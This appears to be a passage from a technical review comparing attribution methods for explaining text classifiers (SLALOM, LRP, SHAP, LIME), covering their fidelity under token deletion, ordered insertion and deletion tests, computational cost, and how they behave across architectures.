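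SLALOM's form makes little difference when a few tokens disappear from a long text. Let $D$ be the deleted tokens and $A$ the sum of their weights $\alpha_i$. SLALOM then predicts that the output falls by

$$F(t) - F(t \setminus D) = \frac{1}{1-A} \sum_{i \in D} \alpha_i\,\bigl(v(t_i) - F(t)\bigr)$$

Without the factor $1/(1-A)$, this is a linear surrogate that gives each token a weight of $\alpha_i(v(t_i) - F(t))$. If we delete ten random tokens out of 200, $A$ averages 5%, so the linear surrogate typically predicts a change about 5% smaller than SLALOM does. The difference is larger when the deleted tokens have large $\alpha_i$.

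A linear surrogate fitted to the same altered texts as SLALOM-fidel should therefore have nearly as low an error. Leemann and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their result is good evidence for fitting a surrogate to the kind of deletion whose effects it will have to predict, but only weak evidence that SLALOM's form is better for this task.

### Inserting and deleting tokens in order

Insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the scores. In the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring tokens first, higher results are better. The insertion test adds the highest-scoring tokens first, and a low result means that the prediction quickly approaches its original value. The table gives averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with SLALOM's tokens ranked by the shortcut score $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$. (The paper's caption labels the IMDB insertion results as deletion results.)

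| Method | IMDB insertion | IMDB deletion | Yelp insertion | Yelp deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.018 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.021 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.049 | 0.852 | 0.029 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.022 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.053 | 0.663 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| Gradient | 0.537 | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.271 |

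SHAP has the best average on every test, though it ties with SLALOM-fidel on IMDB insertion and several other differences are within the reported uncertainty. SLALOM-fidel, which was by far the best at predicting the effect of random deletions, does much worse than SHAP, SLALOM-eff and LRP on Yelp deletion. Neither version of SLALOM beats LRP on all four tests. Only SLALOM-fidel beats it on IMDB insertion, although Leemann and colleagues conclude from those results that SLALOM outperforms LRP.

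LIME's poor averages are mostly due to its results on GPT-2. On IMDB deletion, LIME scored 0.48 for GPT-2 but averaged 0.86 for the other two models, the same as LRP.

### Why the rankings differ

An explanation can rank words correctly but be badly wrong about the size of their effects, or the reverse. For the film review "Funny, warm, overlong", the second column below gives the actual fall in log odds when each word is removed from the full text. The two explanations are invented.

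| Word | Actual fall | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 1.2 | 12 | 0.9 |
| warm | 0.8 | 8 | 1.1 |
| overlong | −1.6 | −16 | −1.6 |

Explanation A has a mean squared error of 125 and Explanation B has one of 0.06. But a deletion test that follows A's ranking removes "funny" first, which lowers the log odds to 0.0, while one that follows B's removes "warm" first and lowers them only to 0.4. A therefore does better at the first step of the test.

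The random and ordered tests also depend on different words. Removing ten random tokens from a 200-token review has a 77% chance of leaving the five most influential tokens in place. The random test therefore mostly measures how well a method predicts the small effects of ordinary words, while the ordered test depends heavily on the few top-ranked words.

Ordered deletion also removes far more than ten tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scored each token in IMDB reviews by how much BERT's output changed when that token alone was masked. These leave-one-out scores exactly predict the effect of masking any one token. Yet in a test that compared removing the highest-scoring tokens first with removing the lowest-scoring first, they scored 3.1, while two variants of LRP scored 6.4 and 6.8 (higher is better). The likely reason is redundancy.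 If a review praises a film in three places, deleting any one of them may change little, so all three can receive low scores even though deleting them together would change the prediction.

SLALOM-fidel may have done poorly on Yelp deletion for the same reason, since it is fitted only to texts with at most five deletions. Its difficulty in separating value from importance may also matter, because the shortcut score depends on both. Ranking tokens by the deletion effects that SLALOM-fidel predicts might work better, but Leemann and colleagues don't report results for that ranking.

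Han and colleagues showed that no method is best for every kind of alteration. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing a test that matches the explanation's purpose. Predicting how the output would change without a particular phrase requires accurate numbers, while finding the words that a classifier relies on most requires an accurate ranking.

### Relevance propagation as a rival

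LRP came close to SHAP in the ordered tests and second in the random one without fitting a surrogate. It starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. For a linear layer in which neuron $i$ has activation $z_i$ and contributes $z_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, the rule is

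$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the share of the output that neuron $j$ has received. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Applied to the linear film surrogate, which outputs 1.4, the rule gives 1.7 to "funny", 1.3 to "warm", −1.7 to "overlong" and 0.1 to the offset. LRP therefore recovers the weights in this case. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this rule gives the same scores as gradient × input on any ReLU network without offsets, so it also recovers contributions from such a network if the network computes a linear function.

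Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. One variant of LRP, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. For a transformer that computes a SLALOM, it gives each token a score of $\alpha_i v(t_i)$, which is the shortcut score on a different scale. As in the film review example, this score can differ greatly from the effect of deleting the word, even though the transformer is very simple.

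A later variant, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. You et al. proved that its rule for products can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, if $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ and the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. A network that multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks. This is a problem for parameter recovery, because scores that depend on the order of multiplication can't be parameters of the function alone.

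On SST, a dataset of short film-review excerpts, CP-LRP's scores correlated at 0.52 with the leave-one-out effects, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP, but AttnLRP did slightly better in the ordered test, with 0.83 against 0.79. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were almost equal and CP-LRP did better in the ordered test. The choice between variants therefore also depends on the data and the test.

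It depends on the model too. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used sentences in which a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The subject determines the right form, so an explanation of a correct choice should point to the subject. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit is a related method that also divides the output among parts of the model.

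| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differs between model families with similar components. They left out methods that sample altered texts, so these results don't show how LRP compares with SHAP or SLALOM on recent models.

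Researchers still use LRP on new kinds of model. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), it was the most faithful method on every architecture tested, as measured by masking genes in order of their scores. The paper notes that LRP's rules must suit the operations in each layer.

One of Leemann and colleagues' main objections to LRP is this implementation effort, which better software has reduced. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic tensor operations instead of whole layers. Its software covered all but one of 31,465 operations across 15 models, including Llama 3.2 and the non-transformer Mamba, without model-specific code. Arras and colleagues also showed how to compute LRP and AttnLRP with ordinary gradient software by changing a few nonlinear operations. Their version of AttnLRP was about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing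 toolbox.

LRP can produce poor scores even when it covers every operation. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that if a transformer adds position embeddings to its input and LRP ignores their share of the relevance, the remaining scores don't add up to the output. LRP also needs access to the model's weights, so it can't explain a model available only through an API. Surrogates such as LIME and SLALOM can, as long as the API returns probabilities.

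### Fidelity against cost

SLALOM-eff takes about half as long as SLALOM-fidel on a small transformer and saves far more time on a large one, but it predicts random deletions less accurately. Part of this trade-off between speed and accuracy is unavoidable. If nothing is known about a model except its outputs, finding the effect of deleting each of 200 tokens takes 201 calls, one for the full text and one for each deletion. These calls process 40,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for SLALOM-eff's two-token texts.

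The rest of the trade-off comes from current algorithms. SLALOM-fidel makes 5,000 calls on nearly full-length texts and so processes almost a million tokens, about 25 times the minimum for single deletions. Leemann and colleagues don't report how its prediction error changes with fewer calls. A combined method could estimate initial scores from two-token texts and then adjust them with a few hundred longer ones. No theorem rules out such a method being nearly as accurate as SLALOM-fidel with a fraction of the computation.

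LRP avoids most of this conflict when the model's weights are accessible. Computing its scores requires only two passes through the network, and a few hundred deletions are enough to test how well the scores predict the model's behaviour on a particular text.

### Readability against expressiveness

Yao and colleagues describe the conflict between fidelity and readability as an optimisation problem. With $E_U(g)$ for the surrogate's error on the inputs $U$ that people will use it for, and $C(g)$ for its complexity, the best surrogate is the solution of

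$$\min_{g \in G} \; E_U(g) + \lambda\, C(g)$$

The printed formula minimises faithfulness, but the aim is clearly to minimise error. The objective resembles LIME's, except that the explanation's purpose determines the inputs. The number $\lambda$ represents how much accuracy a reader will give up for simplicity.

A pairwise surrogate can reproduce any linear one by setting its interaction terms to zero, so its best possible error is never higher. That error can be much lower, but readers then have far more terms to consider.

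The number of parameters is only a rough guide to readability. SPEX's surrogates for long reviews had fewer terms than a linear surrogate has weights, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow. Sparsity shortens the explanation but does not make each term simpler. Yao and colleagues suggest pairing a complex surrogate with readable summaries, such as plots of individual effects or a short set of rules.

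SLALOM and linear surrogates are different model classes, and neither contains the other. SLALOM gives each token an importance score as well as a value score, which lets it describe how words compete for weight, but the importance scores barely helped in the ordered tests. On Yelp deletion, SLALOM-eff scored 0.801 whether Leemann and colleagues ranked tokens by value alone or by the shortcut, which also uses importance. On IMDB deletion, it scored 0.851 with value alone and 0.852 with the shortcut. A reader who only wants a ranking can therefore ignore the importance scores, which are mainly useful for predicting what happens when words appear in new combinations.

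### Learnability and unknown architectures

The conflict over architecture follows from a short proof. For a text that consists of one repeated word, a SLALOM gives the same output however many copies there are, while a linear model's output changes with each copy unless the word's weight is zero. A function that belongs to both classes must therefore give every word a weight of zero, which makes it constant. Better fitting cannot make SLALOM recover a non-constant linear model on texts of every length. Leemann and colleagues advise against using SLALOM to explain models that capture a linear relation. They recommend it only for models known to have attention-like nonlinearities, and suggest that methods designed for any model may be preferable if the architecture is unknown.

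SLALOM still did well on a model without attention, a three-layer feed-forward network that Leemann and colleagues trained to classify film reviews from TF-IDF features. These features count each word in a text and give more weight to words that are rare across texts.

| Test | SHAP | LIME | SLALOM-eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (lower is better) | 0.0120 | 0.0053 | 0.0039 |
| Deletion (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.948 | 0.960 |

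The paper attributes this to SLALOM's general expressivity. Another possible reason is that TF-IDF software often rescales every text's features to the same length. In that case, a text containing only "funny" has the same features however often the word appears, so the network would share the property that separates SLALOM from linear models. The paper doesn't say whether the features were rescaled. These tests measure only how the words are ranked, so a good result doesn't show that SLALOM predicted the network's outputs accurately.

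SLALOM did worse on Mamba, which reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal state instead of using attention. In the comparison with human-marked words, SLALOM's value scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.615 for Mamba-2.8B and 0.739 for BLOOM-7.1B. The importance scores had an area of 0.437 for Mamba, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.712 for BLOOM. This large drop suggests that the importance scores may have no clear meaning for a model without attention.

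Someone who doesn't know the model's architecture can fit a linear surrogate and a SLALOM to the same model outputs, then compare their errors on texts that weren't used to fit either one. Only these test texts require extra model calls. They should vary widely in length, because the two surrogates can make almost identical predictions when only a few tokens are removed from a long text.
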